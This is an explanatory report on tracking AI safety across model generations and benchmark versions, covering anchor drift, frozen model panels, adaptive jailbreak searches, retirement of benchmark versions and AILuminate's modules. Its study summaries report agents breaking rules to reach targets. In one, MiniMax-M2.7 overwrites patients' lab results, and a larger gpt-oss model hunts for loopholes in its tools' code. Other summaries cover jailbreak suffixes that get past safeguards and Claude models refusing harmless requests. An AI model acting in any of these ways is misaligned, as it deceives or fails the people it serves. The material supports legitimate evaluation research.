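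Selecting prompts for difficulty also changes the standard over time, but in a different way. QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, periodically regenerates the prompts for SSPBench Safety and always tests models on the latest version. It runs candidate prompts on a panel of models and drops those that every model refuses or every model answers. It also drops prompts that closely resemble public ones, which should reduce the effect of leakage.

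Selecting prompts with a panel of current models keeps the test useful for separating those models. But as the panel becomes safer, harder prompts replace more of the easy ones. The average rate of safe responses could then stay at 70% for years while the models improved greatly. Like AILuminate's reference system, this selection process measures models against their contemporaries. To show progress as well, the publisher would have to test some systems on consecutive versions of the benchmark or keep using some of the old prompts.

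### Anchors that drift

Keeping part of the old set works only if those anchor items keep their difficulty relative to other prompts. Their violation rate can change from year to year, since safer models should fail them less often. But if some prompts become easier much faster than the rest, improvement on the anchors no longer represents general improvement.

Suppose half of the anchors use the pretext that the user is a safety researcher and the other half ask directly. Developers then train their models to see through this one pretext:

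| Prompts | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher pretext | 10% | 1% |
| Direct requests | 2% | 2% |
| All anchors | 6% | 1.5% |

The violation rate on the anchors has fallen to a quarter of what it was, although the model handles direct requests no better. The error grows if an analyst uses these anchors to link a new set of prompts. If this year's model fails 5% of the new prompts, the change on the anchors, measured in log-odds, would lead the analyst to estimate that last year's model would have failed about 18% of them. But if the new prompts don't use the researcher pretext, last year's model might also have failed 5%, in which case the large improvement would come entirely from the link.

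Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied a similar problem between families of models, such as Llama and Qwen. They searched five capability benchmarks for items with differential item functioning (DIF), meaning items that were unusually easy or hard for one family after allowing for the models' abilities. They then re-ranked the models using only the half of the items with the smallest family differences, weighted to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty.

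The overall rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, but models with close scores often changed places. On four of the five benchmarks, this happened to 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other. Random selections of the same number of items typically reversed 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected items reversed no more pairs than random ones did. No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks.

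These results compare the capabilities of model families, not the safety of model generations, so they are indirect evidence of anchor drift. But they show that two sets of items with the same mix of subjects and difficulty can favour different models. New training methods could plausibly create similar differences between generations of models.

A publisher could adapt the method by grouping models by release date, but Zheng and Yang had between 204 and 673 models in each ranking analysis, and a safety benchmark may have only a few dozen. With so few models, checking groups of prompts is more realistic than checking individual ones. AILuminate's prompts already imitate two kinds of user, one who asks directly and one who uses a simple pretext, so MLCommons could track whether the gap in results between them changes over time.

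An anchor that drifts can still be worth keeping. In the example, the model really did become better at resisting the researcher pretext, and a buyer may care about that. The publisher should leave those prompts out of the calculation that links the versions but continue to report their results. It also needs enough other anchors to replace them in that calculation, from several categories and styles of request.

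### Withdrawn models and a standing panel

Most of these checks require running the old models. A publisher can rescore saved responses without them, but needs a working model to get answers to new prompts. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can test it on a regenerated set or a new category, or check whether an anchor has drifted.

METR's time horizons are among the most important measurements affected. In the set of 62 AI systems that Costa compiled, 26 closed models have a time horizon, but none of the 35 open-weight models does. As developers withdraw the closed models, it will become impossible to rerun them to link METR's existing results to a future version of its test.

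Publishers can prepare for this by testing closed models on reserve prompts while the models are still available and saving the responses. A more lasting solution is the standing panel of open-weight models that Costa describes. The publisher stores the models' weights, the software that runs them and all the settings, then tests the same models on every version of the benchmark. Because the models don't change, any change in their scores beyond ordinary noise must come from the test.

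A panel also helps to detect leakage, since frozen models can't train on prompts that leak after their release. Suppose a publisher tests a panel and a new chatbot on old prompts and on fresh ones written to the same specification:

| | Old prompts | Fresh prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the panel | 4% | 5% | +1 point |
| New chatbot | 1% | 4% | +3 points |

The panel's results suggest that the fresh prompts are slightly harder, but not hard enough to explain the chatbot's much larger rise. Either its developer has optimised for the old prompts, or the fresh ones happen to expose a weakness that the panel doesn't share. Testing other new chatbots would help distinguish these explanations.

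The panel has to be large as well as permanent, because linking versions through only a few shared systems reliably reveals only big distortions. The publisher should also add recent models each year without removing the old ones. If all the panel's models date from 2024, they may fail far more often than current systems, and their results won't show how a new version of the benchmark behaves at very low violation rates. Even a large, updated panel of open-weight models running on the publisher's computers won't represent commercial chatbots with extra safety filters.

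MLCommons could build part of the panel from AILuminate's reference systems by keeping each one after a better system replaces it. These systems already have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they are easy to store and run. With every new version of the benchmark, MLCommons could then report how the current standard compares with earlier ones.

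## What repeated tests of successive models have found

Several research groups have run the same test on successive models, and their main results conflict. One group found that newer models are much safer. In three other studies, the newer model did worse than the older one in roughly half of the comparisons.

### A downward trend across 72 models

Newer models tended to be safer in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, which tested 72 language models controlling a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. A single judge, GPT-5.4, classified each response by whether it broke a principle of medical ethics. Violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, and their rank correlation with release date was −0.612.

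A rank correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep it is, so the researchers also fitted a regression to 45 open-weight models. On average, a model one standard deviation newer than another of the same size had a violation rate about 13 percentage points lower.

The overall correlation of −0.612 probably overstates the trend. The correlation was −0.403 among proprietary models and −0.463 among open-weight models. The overall correlation is most likely stronger because the proprietary models in the sample were newer on average. They also had a much lower median violation rate, 23.7% against 72.8% for open-weight models. If so, part of the overall trend comes from changes over time in the mix of proprietary and open-weight models in the sample.

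Newer models tend to be safer, but even a strong correlation leaves many exceptions. If release dates and violation rates roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of −0.612 means that the newer of two randomly chosen models is safer about 72% of the time. If both are proprietary or both are open-weight, the figure is about 65%, so the older model would be safer in about a third of those pairs.

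Some of the safest recent models also refused many harmless instructions. The average over-refusal rate was 11.9%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%. Claude is one of the families with a trade-off between violations and over-refusal, so its improvement came with more over-refusal, which the violation rate doesn't measure.

### Nine successors under pressure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests a different risk, that an agent will break rules to reach a target without being told to break them. In one scenario from the benchmark, ODCV-Bench, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 treated 25 other patients' lab results as data entry errors and overwrote them.

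There are 40 scenarios, each with two wordings. One wording demands the target, and the other only makes it attractive. A panel of four language models rates each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation. Li and colleagues ran the test on nine pairs of older and newer models:

| Family | Older model | Newer model | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
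| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
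| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Five successors did better than their predecessors and four did worse, but this count is weak evidence because seven of the nine intervals include zero. The two clear changes, in Grok and GPT, were both for the worse. With nine independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. After a rough correction for this, Grok's change is still clear and GPT's is borderline.

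The results differ for average severity, which fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro and rose clearly only for Grok. GLM's average dropped from 1.96 to 0.92 while its violation rate barely changed, so the rate alone doesn't show this improvement.

The judging also differed slightly within some pairs, although the design was meant to keep everything fixed. Li and colleagues don't let a model judge its own runs, and GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 are both on the panel, so these two models had three judges while their predecessors had four. If their verdicts on themselves had counted, the rises would still have been large, at about 11 points for GPT and 19 for Grok.

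Forty scenarios is also a small sample, and results depend heavily on the details of each scenario. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they checked experimental data for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when they did nearly the same job for a grant renewal. Halving the width of the intervals in the table would take about 160 scenarios.

### Forty comparisons between generations

*The Moving Target* tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all smaller open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks. The researchers scored the answers against answer keys, and higher scores are better. Each family has two steps from one generation to the next, which gives 40 transitions across the four families and five benchmarks.

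Scores changed by 8.0 points on average, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 9.1. If the models hadn't changed, chance would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. Good evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that nobody should carry a score over from one release to the next without retesting.

They also report that 47.5% of the transitions were regressions. The published scores still rose by an average of about 2.3 points per transition. The 8.0-point average is larger because it ignores direction. Six of the 19 regressions were of two points or less, which could easily be noise. Of the changes larger than five points, 18 were improvements and seven were regressions.

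An average across benchmarks can also hide a steady decline in one of them, as the results for Gemma show:

| Benchmark | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 44.8% | 35.2% | 29.7% |
| BBQ (bias) | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| CrowS-Pairs (bias) | 55.5% | 51.2% | 57.5% |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 62.7% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| XSTest (refusal) | 64.2% | 77.8% | 77.0% |
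| Average | 51.8% | 52.6% | 59.8% |

Gemma's average score rose with each successive model, while its truthfulness score fell by 15 points. Most of the rise in the average came from a single jump in its BBQ score.

The researchers adapted four of the five benchmarks, and for ToxiGen and XSTest they derived the correct answers from simple rules. They also ran the models in a compressed form. These numbers therefore don't show how the models would score on the benchmarks as other people use them.

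### The same prompts with and without images

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used human raters instead of automated ones. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. Half were text-only, and the other half were versions of the same requests with an image. Ford and colleagues ran the prompts on four models, then on four successors. The table gives the share of prompts that drew out harmful content.

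| Models | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% |
| Pixtral 12B to Large | 62% to 55% | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 39% to 34% | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% |

The overall rate rose for GPT and fell for Qwen because of the image prompts. On text prompts alone, GPT improved and Qwen became slightly worse, so a text-only benchmark would have shown the opposite change for both families.

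GPT-4o's text-only rate is 30% in the table but 4.3% in the paper's main text. The lower figure would turn GPT's small improvement on text into a large deterioration. The 30% is more likely to be right, because it agrees with the changes that Ford and colleagues report elsewhere.

The raters also changed, with 17 people rating the first round and 12 rating the second, for a total of 82,256 ratings. The statistical model accounts for some raters being stricter than others, but the change still made the results less certain. Comparisons between GPT-4o and other first-round models have standard errors of about 0.06 on the statistical model's scale, while those between GPT-4o and second-round models have errors of about 0.24. Having the second group rate some of the first-round responses would have reduced this uncertainty.

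The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than the older ones. That probably contributed to their higher rates, since a model that refuses can't give a harmful answer. Refusing less may also have made them more useful, but prompts written to draw out harm don't measure usefulness.

### Why the results disagree

Three of these studies tested GPT models. Newer GPT models had lower violation rates in the robotic health attendant study, but rates rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the study by Ford and colleagues and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 on ODCV-Bench. These results can all be true because the studies measured different things over different periods.

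The hospital robot receives openly harmful commands, so a model can pass by refusing. On ODCV-Bench, the request itself is legitimate, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help much, and a more capable agent may find more ways to cheat. Li and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. In 10 of 80 runs, the larger model broke a rule where the smaller one didn't, and the reverse happened in four. The larger model was more likely to read the source code of its tools and find loopholes. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because the larger of two Qwen models was usually safer.

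The models in the robot study also had more room to improve. They came out between January 2024 and April 2026 and include GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a violation rate of 93.3%. ODCV-Bench compares recent models with predecessors from 2025. Violation rates can fall over a long period even if they often rise from one release to the next.

The studies also judge responses differently, using a single language model, a panel, an answer key or a group of people, so the levels they report can't be compared.

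The studies also summarise change with different statistics, which favour different conclusions. A rank correlation does not show the size of a change, an average absolute change does not show its direction, and a count of better and worse successors gives a one-point rise the same weight as a 23-point rise.

### Adaptive testing

All four studies used the same prompts for every model. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so fixed prompts can't measure how well a model resists them. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, adapted the prompts to each model, using a program that started from a standard collection of harmful requests, tried many variations and kept the ones that a judge rated most harmful. Mitra ran this search three times on each of four Gemma generations, with a different random seed each time.

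| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive prompts, overall | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation across seeds, in points | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Adaptive prompts, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Adaptive prompts, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Fixed prompts, overall | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Each model faced different prompts, but the starting material, the search program, the number of attempts, the judge and the definition of success were the same. The test therefore compares how much harm the same effort can draw out of each model, whereas a fixed test compares how models respond to the same requests. A model could improve on a fixed test but not on this one, for instance if its developer blocked well-known requests but left close variations open.

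The successful prompts that the search had collected against Gemma 3 worked only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, while a new search on Gemma 4 reached a 12.3% success rate. A benchmark that keeps only last year's successful attacks can therefore make a new model look several times safer than it is, which is a practical reason to use adaptive testing.

Gemma 3 did worst with every seed, but Mitra claims no statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and in two of them every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. An earlier version of the paper reported p-values near 0.03 because of a programming error.

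The fixed prompts in the last row of the table also show the rise and fall, although Mitra argues that static benchmarks would miss it entirely. Gemma 3 failed about 45 of the 400 fixed prompts and Gemma 2 about 21, a difference of roughly three standard errors. The adaptive test showed that all four models were more vulnerable than the fixed prompts suggested.

The category results again move in opposite directions. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, the overall rate fell from 19.0% to 12.3%, but the misinformation rate rose from 16.7% to 52.8%. The 52.8% figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across the three seeds.

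The first three Gemma models are also the ones tested in *The Moving Target*. Gemma 3 had the best average there, but the worst with adaptive prompts. Neither study isolates the effect of a new generation, because each Gemma model is bigger than the last and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images.

Adaptive tests depend heavily on the judge, since they search for responses that the judge labels harmful, including those it mislabels. When a larger model checked 46 harmful verdicts, it confirmed only 34. Results also depend on the definition of success. Mitra's earlier version counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which put Gemma 3 at 68.7% and Gemma 4 at 33.9%. The four generations ranked in the same order under both definitions, but comparing the old figure for Gemma 3 with the new one for Gemma 4 would have made the improvement look more than twice as large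 as it was.

Results from adaptive tests are also hard to keep comparable over a long series because attack methods improve. A search program from 2026 will eventually stop representing what attackers can do, and results from its replacement won't be comparable with earlier ones unless the publisher also runs the new program on the old models.

### Trends in real conversations

Researchers can also track safety over time by examining what models told real users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The study found 15,555 conversations about health from December 2022 to February 2026 and used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to rate the answers. Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of these conversations contained a high-risk answer.

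The share rose with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded its models.

The same judge rated all the conversations, but the questions differed between models. Of the conversations about symptoms or the care of a condition, 33% to 48% were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 10% for every model. If symptom and care questions make up a fifth of conversations with an old model and half of those with a new one, the overall rate rises from 16% to 25% even though the models are equally safe.

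Longer conversations could have the same effect, because the worst answer determines a conversation's rating. If 5% of answers are high-risk, a conversation with three answers has a 14% chance of containing one, and a conversation with six has a 26% chance. People who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 also probably differ from those who joined in 2025, and people who come to trust it may ask about more serious problems.

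To compare models, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used only conversations in which a single model gave all the answers. This makes clear which model was responsible, but it doesn't make the users or their questions alike. Finding the same rise in four countries makes a local coincidence unlikely, but people everywhere may have started asking ChatGPT more serious questions.

They also rated every answer a second time using information the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were rated unsafe for the person asking. A diet that involves fasting, for example, is riskier for someone with an eating disorder. The second rating better reflects the danger to each user, but it could distort a trend. Information about the user builds up with every conversation, so the judge has more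 reasons to rate later answers as risky, and later answers tend to come from newer models.

An analyst could remove part of the confounding by calculating each model's rate for each type of question, then weighting those rates by the same mix of questions for every model. Comparing different models' answers to the same user would also help. The cleanest check would be to send a fixed sample of real opening questions to each model, although this leaves out the rest of each conversation and works only for models that are still available.

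### Safer, or only more capable?

de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, studied the security of code written by language models. They gave 119 programming tasks to 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family. Each model attempted each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. No judge was necessary, because one automatic test checks whether a program works and another attacks it.

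In every family, the newest release wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the first one did. But the newer models also wrote more working programs in general, so de Moura and colleagues looked at the gap between the two rates. In this invented example, the new model is safer by two measures and no safer by the third:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 60% | 80% |
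| Programs that work and are secure | 40% | 60% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Insecure share of working programs | 33% | 25% |

A working program from the new model is less likely to be insecure than one from the older model. However, both models produce 20 working but insecure programs per 100 attempts, and those are the dangerous ones, because a program that doesn't work is unlikely to be used.

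None of the seven model families closed the gap, but all of them narrowed it significantly by at least one measure. Google's newest models did not narrow it significantly when they had only one attempt per task. Memory and integer errors also returned in the newest proprietary models after their predecessors had avoided them.

An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. It covered GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and the gap between capability and safety narrowed for the first two but not for Llama, the only open-weight family. Llama's result suggested a problem with open-weight models in general, but one family is weak evidence for that, and the gap narrowed in all five of the other open-weight families that de Moura and colleagues tested.

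The same issue affects chatbots. A weak model may seem safe because it can't give useful instructions for anything dangerous, so safety scores can get worse as models become more capable, even if they comply with dangerous requests no more often.

### What a trend claim must report

Someone who claims that models are becoming safer, or less safe, should report at least the following:

- The exact model versions and test dates, how the researchers chose the models, and whether size or other features changed as well as the generation.
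- Everything that stayed the same, including the judge and the settings. For adaptive tests, this means the search program, the number of attempts and the definition of success.
- The size and direction of each change, with an uncertainty interval for the change itself.
- All the comparisons, including those that found no clear difference.
- Results for each risk category, along with over-refusal and any change in capability that affects the score.
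- For data from real use, the mix of users and questions behind each model's rate.

The interval for the change matters because two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference between them excludes zero. Li and colleagues compared Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B scenario by scenario on ODCV-Bench, where both models faced the same scenarios, and found a difference of 19.1 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 32.9. The separate intervals (48.7% to 76.2% for Grok 4.20 and 30.0% to 57.5% for Qwen3.6-27B) overlap, which might suggest that the models could be equally safe.

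Li and colleagues say their benchmark can compare versions of a model on the same scenarios, but can't estimate how often agents break rules in real use or show which training methods are to blame. Their results support the claim that GPT-5.5 broke rules more often than GPT-5.1 on these 40 scenarios, but not the broader claim that AI agents are becoming less safe.

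## When to retire a version and how to publish the next one

When publishers release a new version of a benchmark, they must decide how people may use the old one. Ghosh and colleagues describe MLCommons' rules for AILuminate. Anyone who publishes a result must give the version number and must prominently declare results from deprecated versions "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". MLCommons allows new results from a deprecated version only for developers' internal use while they build a system, or in scientific publications that also report results from the newest version. If a company breaks the rules, MLCommons can restrict its use of the trademark, correct the record publicly or ban the system from the benchmark permanently.

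MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow people to compare an official result only with results from the same benchmark, version and language. A company therefore can't advertise that its chatbot rose from Good on v1.0 to Very Good on a later version, even if the chatbot did become safer.

### The case for retirement

The longer a version is in use, the more likely its prompts are to leak, and leaked prompts make new models look safer than they are. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company held back the data for its chemistry benchmark. A publisher may not notice a leak for some time. For v1.0, MLCommons relied on adding new prompts periodically and comparing results on new and old ones. Ghosh and colleagues' list of the safeguards it had adopted for that version does not include searching the internet for leaked prompts.

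Old versions also omit harms and attacks that people have learned about since. To measure how much one such omission can matter, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, ran nine models on HarmBench's plain harmful requests, then on requests with an added string of text that an automated search had found to get past models' safeguards. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Plain requests | With the added text |
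|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 |

The added text lowered scores by an average of 25.9% across all nine models. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third to sixth place, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. A buyer who relied on the plain requests would have chosen GPT-4 Turbo over GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4 Turbo was much easier to attack.

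Publishers have good reason to move old grades off the page where buyers look for current ones. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security, and a buyer who sees "Very Good" may never look for the version number. Adding a warning to the old results may not be enough, since AILuminate's designers list users who don't read disclaimers among the ways a benchmark can fail.

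These arguments give a publisher good grounds to forbid the use of old results as proof of safety, but weaker grounds to forbid all use of them. Leaks and omissions nearly always make a system look safer than it is, so they make a pass less convincing but don't excuse a failure. If a new chatbot gives unsafe responses to 6% of the prompts in a retired version, and the buyer's limit is 3.5%, the buyer should want an explanation. The main exceptions are failures caused by a faulty judge or by a policy that has since become more permissive.

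Retiring a version can also leave buyers without valid grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English grades for 15 systems, all from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If MLCommons deprecated v1.0 on the day it launched a successor, none of these systems would have a valid grade until MLCommons retested it. MLCommons plans to retest systems periodically, but it can't retest one that the developer has withdrawn. It would be safer to have grades on the new version ready before the old ones lapse.

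### The case for continuity

Continuing to run an old version can show that a successor model is worse than its predecessor. If the predecessor is still available, it is usually better to run it on the new version, because the prompts are fresh and cover more harms. The argument for continuing to run the old version is strongest when developers have withdrawn the earlier models, because those models can't be tested on the new version. A new model can then be compared with them only if someone runs it on the old one.

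Supporters of continuity also worry that the owner of a benchmark could use a new version to erase an unfavourable record. How likely this is depends on the owner. MLCommons has over 125 members, and technical experts from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on the AILuminate working group, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*. Companies that make AI systems therefore have some influence over the test. But a new version cancels good grades as well as bad ones, and 12 of the 15 English grades are Good or Very Good. The working group also makes design decisions by consensus, so one company would find it hard to arrange a reset for its own benefit.

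A developer that writes its own tests has more freedom to change them. Developers often report such tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. If the new model does badly on an old test, the developer can replace the test, and outsiders who don't have the prompts can't check how the model would have scored on the old one.

The same developer can also avoid the problem most easily, because it still has its old models. If it adds a category for emotional reliance on chatbots, for instance, it can run the previous model on the same prompts and publish both results. A system card that gives only the new model's rate sets a baseline for later models, but it can't support a claim that the new model handles emotional reliance better than the old one.

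A series of benchmark results can end without anyone deciding to retire the test. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but state-of-the-art models had been evaluated on only 12 of them as of March 2024. Most series of this kind end because people stop running the test, and nobody links the results to a replacement. When Kaiyom and colleagues checked which of five benchmarks had published results for 24 prominent models, they also needed a separate symbol for cases where only an earlier version of the model had been tested.

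Systems can also be left out of the results. On its page of French results, MLCommons lists three systems it omitted because their makers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for them to be excluded: a preview of xAI's Grok-3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and an Nvidia version of Llama. If makers of weak systems opt out more often over time, the average grade will improve even if no system does. Naming the omitted systems at least lets readers see what is missing.

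### Unfit for a decision, useful for a trend

An old benchmark version becomes unsuitable for release decisions once it no longer covers today's harms. It can still be used to track trends long after that, because tracking a trend requires a test that has stayed the same.

Results on a retired version are better evidence that a model has become less safe than that it has become safer, because leaked prompts push the violation rate down. Suppose a developer runs three successive chatbots on a retired version and gets violation rates of 2.0%, 1.2% and 2.6%. Leaked prompts could have caused the fall to 1.2%, but they can't easily explain the rise to 2.6%. None of these results shows that a chatbot is safe enough to release, because the retired version omits harms that matter now.

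A rise in the flagged rate still needs checking, because the old judge may misclassify responses in the newer chatbot's style, or the chatbot may only have become more capable. With 12,000 prompts, a rate of 2.6% means 312 flagged responses, few enough for people to read them all.

A saturated version can still serve as an alarm, because a sudden jump from near zero to 1% would be a useful warning. The alarm stops working when the publisher can no longer run the judge, or when the old policy conflicts with the current one. If the publisher finds a scoring error, it should correct the old results or withdraw them for all purposes.

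It therefore makes sense to give each version two retirement dates, one for decisions and a later one for measurement. MLCommons' exceptions for development and research have roughly this effect. The exception for scientific publications could also help link two versions, because each publication would report the same system's results on both. But the messaging guidelines prohibit publishing any AILuminate results except the official ones on MLCommons' website. Under a strict reading, researchers couldn't publish their own practice-test results even as part of such a comparison, so MLCommons would have to link the versions itself.

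### Four publishing designs

Suppose a publisher's benchmark has 12 categories with 1,000 prompts each, and the publisher wants to add a thirteenth of the same size. It tested 15 earlier systems on the old version and plans to test 15 current ones. The table compares four ways to publish the next version. The publisher also rewrites the old prompts in every option except the second.

| Design | Prompts to write | Responses to collect | Coverage | Strength of the trend claim |
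|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 13,000 | 195,000 | Current harms, with fresh prompts | None across versions |
| Core set plus a new module | 1,000 | 195,000 | Current harms, but the core prompts age | Strong in the old categories while the core stays sound; the new category starts from zero |
| Two versions in parallel for a period | 13,000 | 375,000 | Current harms, with fresh prompts | Strong within each version; between versions, only as good as the link |
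| Full rerun of old models | 13,000 | 390,000 | Current harms, with fresh prompts | Strongest, but only for models that still run |

Replacing the old version makes sense when it was a trial or had serious faults, as with MLCommons' v0.5. When a publisher replaces an established benchmark, it loses much more than it saves.

Keeping a core set and adding new modules takes the least work, since the publisher writes only 1,000 prompts. It also combines well with a partial rerun, in which the 15 earlier systems answer only the new prompts. This adds 15,000 responses and provides scores for those systems in the new category. The total is 210,000 responses, little more than half the number needed for a full rerun. But leaked or drifting core prompts would make the old series unreliable, so the publisher has to keep checking them against fresh ones.

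The US National Assessment permanently runs two versions in parallel. A benchmark publisher could do so for a limited period, which should include at least one change of model generation. The publisher can then test both the old models and their successors on both versions, and check whether the same models improved on each. Testing only one generation would show how the score levels differ between versions, but not whether the improvements match.

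A full rerun makes it unnecessary to link scores between versions, since every model takes the same test. However, it can introduce survivorship bias because withdrawn models can't be retested. If developers have withdrawn five of the 15 earlier systems, the new series covers only the remaining ten, and open-weight models may be overrepresented among them.

Publishers can mix these designs within one release. MLPerf Inference, for example, is MLCommons' benchmark suite for the speed of AI hardware and software. Version 6.0, which MLCommons (2026) described as the suite's most significant revision so far, added or updated five of the 11 data-centre tests. Buyers may be able to follow a system's progress from the previous version on the other six, provided their rules also stayed the same.

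Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by capability, keeps a public list of the tests it has replaced. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current index and 14 under "Legacy Evaluations". One of the legacy tests is an earlier version of a coding test in the current index. Publishers of safety benchmarks could do the same to keep old methods on record without presenting them as current.

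### AILuminate as a set of modules

MLCommons has extended AILuminate mainly by adding separate benchmarks. It describes a family with two branches, Safety and Jailbreak, which use the same 12 hazard categories. Safety is at v1.0 and has separate results for English and French. MLCommons lists Chinese among the family's languages but also describes it, along with Hindi, as still in development.

MLCommons has numbered the French release of its benchmark inconsistently. It announced the release as v1.1 in February 2025, but its overview of the benchmark places both English and French under v1.0. This matters because companies have to cite the version number with every grade, and results count as compatible only if the version matches.

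Separate language modules protect the English series, because French prompts can't change an English score. They also make it easier to avoid false comparisons between languages. The prompts differ, and each grade depends on how well the best accessible systems do in that language. The small model Gemma 2 9b is graded Very Good in English and Good in French, for example, but these grades don't show that it is less safe in French.

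The Jailbreak benchmark tests whether a system stays safe when users disguise harmful requests or otherwise try to defeat its safeguards. The draft, v0.5, covers only English, both text alone and text with images. MLCommons scheduled v1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, followed by regular updates for new attack techniques. Maple and colleagues described v1.0 in a 2026 paper. MLCommons reports that all 39 models did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. The new module revealed this shared weakness without changing the Safety series.

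The modules are not fully independent, though. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses the Safety result as its baseline and calls the difference between the two results the resilience gap. Suppose a system has a violation rate of 1% on Safety and 6% under attack, a gap of 5 points. If harder prompts in a new version of Safety raise the system's baseline rate to 2.5%, the gap shrinks to 3.5 points, although the system is no better at resisting attacks. A resilience gap therefore needs to be reported with the version numbers of both the Safety and Jailbreak benchmarks.

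MLCommons leaves it to users to combine the modules into a composite score, which they may publish if they cite each official result and explain their method. MLCommons doesn't endorse these composites. This is sensible because an official overall score would jump whenever MLCommons added a module.

### HELM Safety, a benchmark made of benchmarks

Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety v1.0 from five existing benchmarks that cover six types of risk, such as violence, fraud and discrimination. The overall score is the mean of the five benchmark scores. A later version could replace one benchmark and continue the series of scores for the other four.

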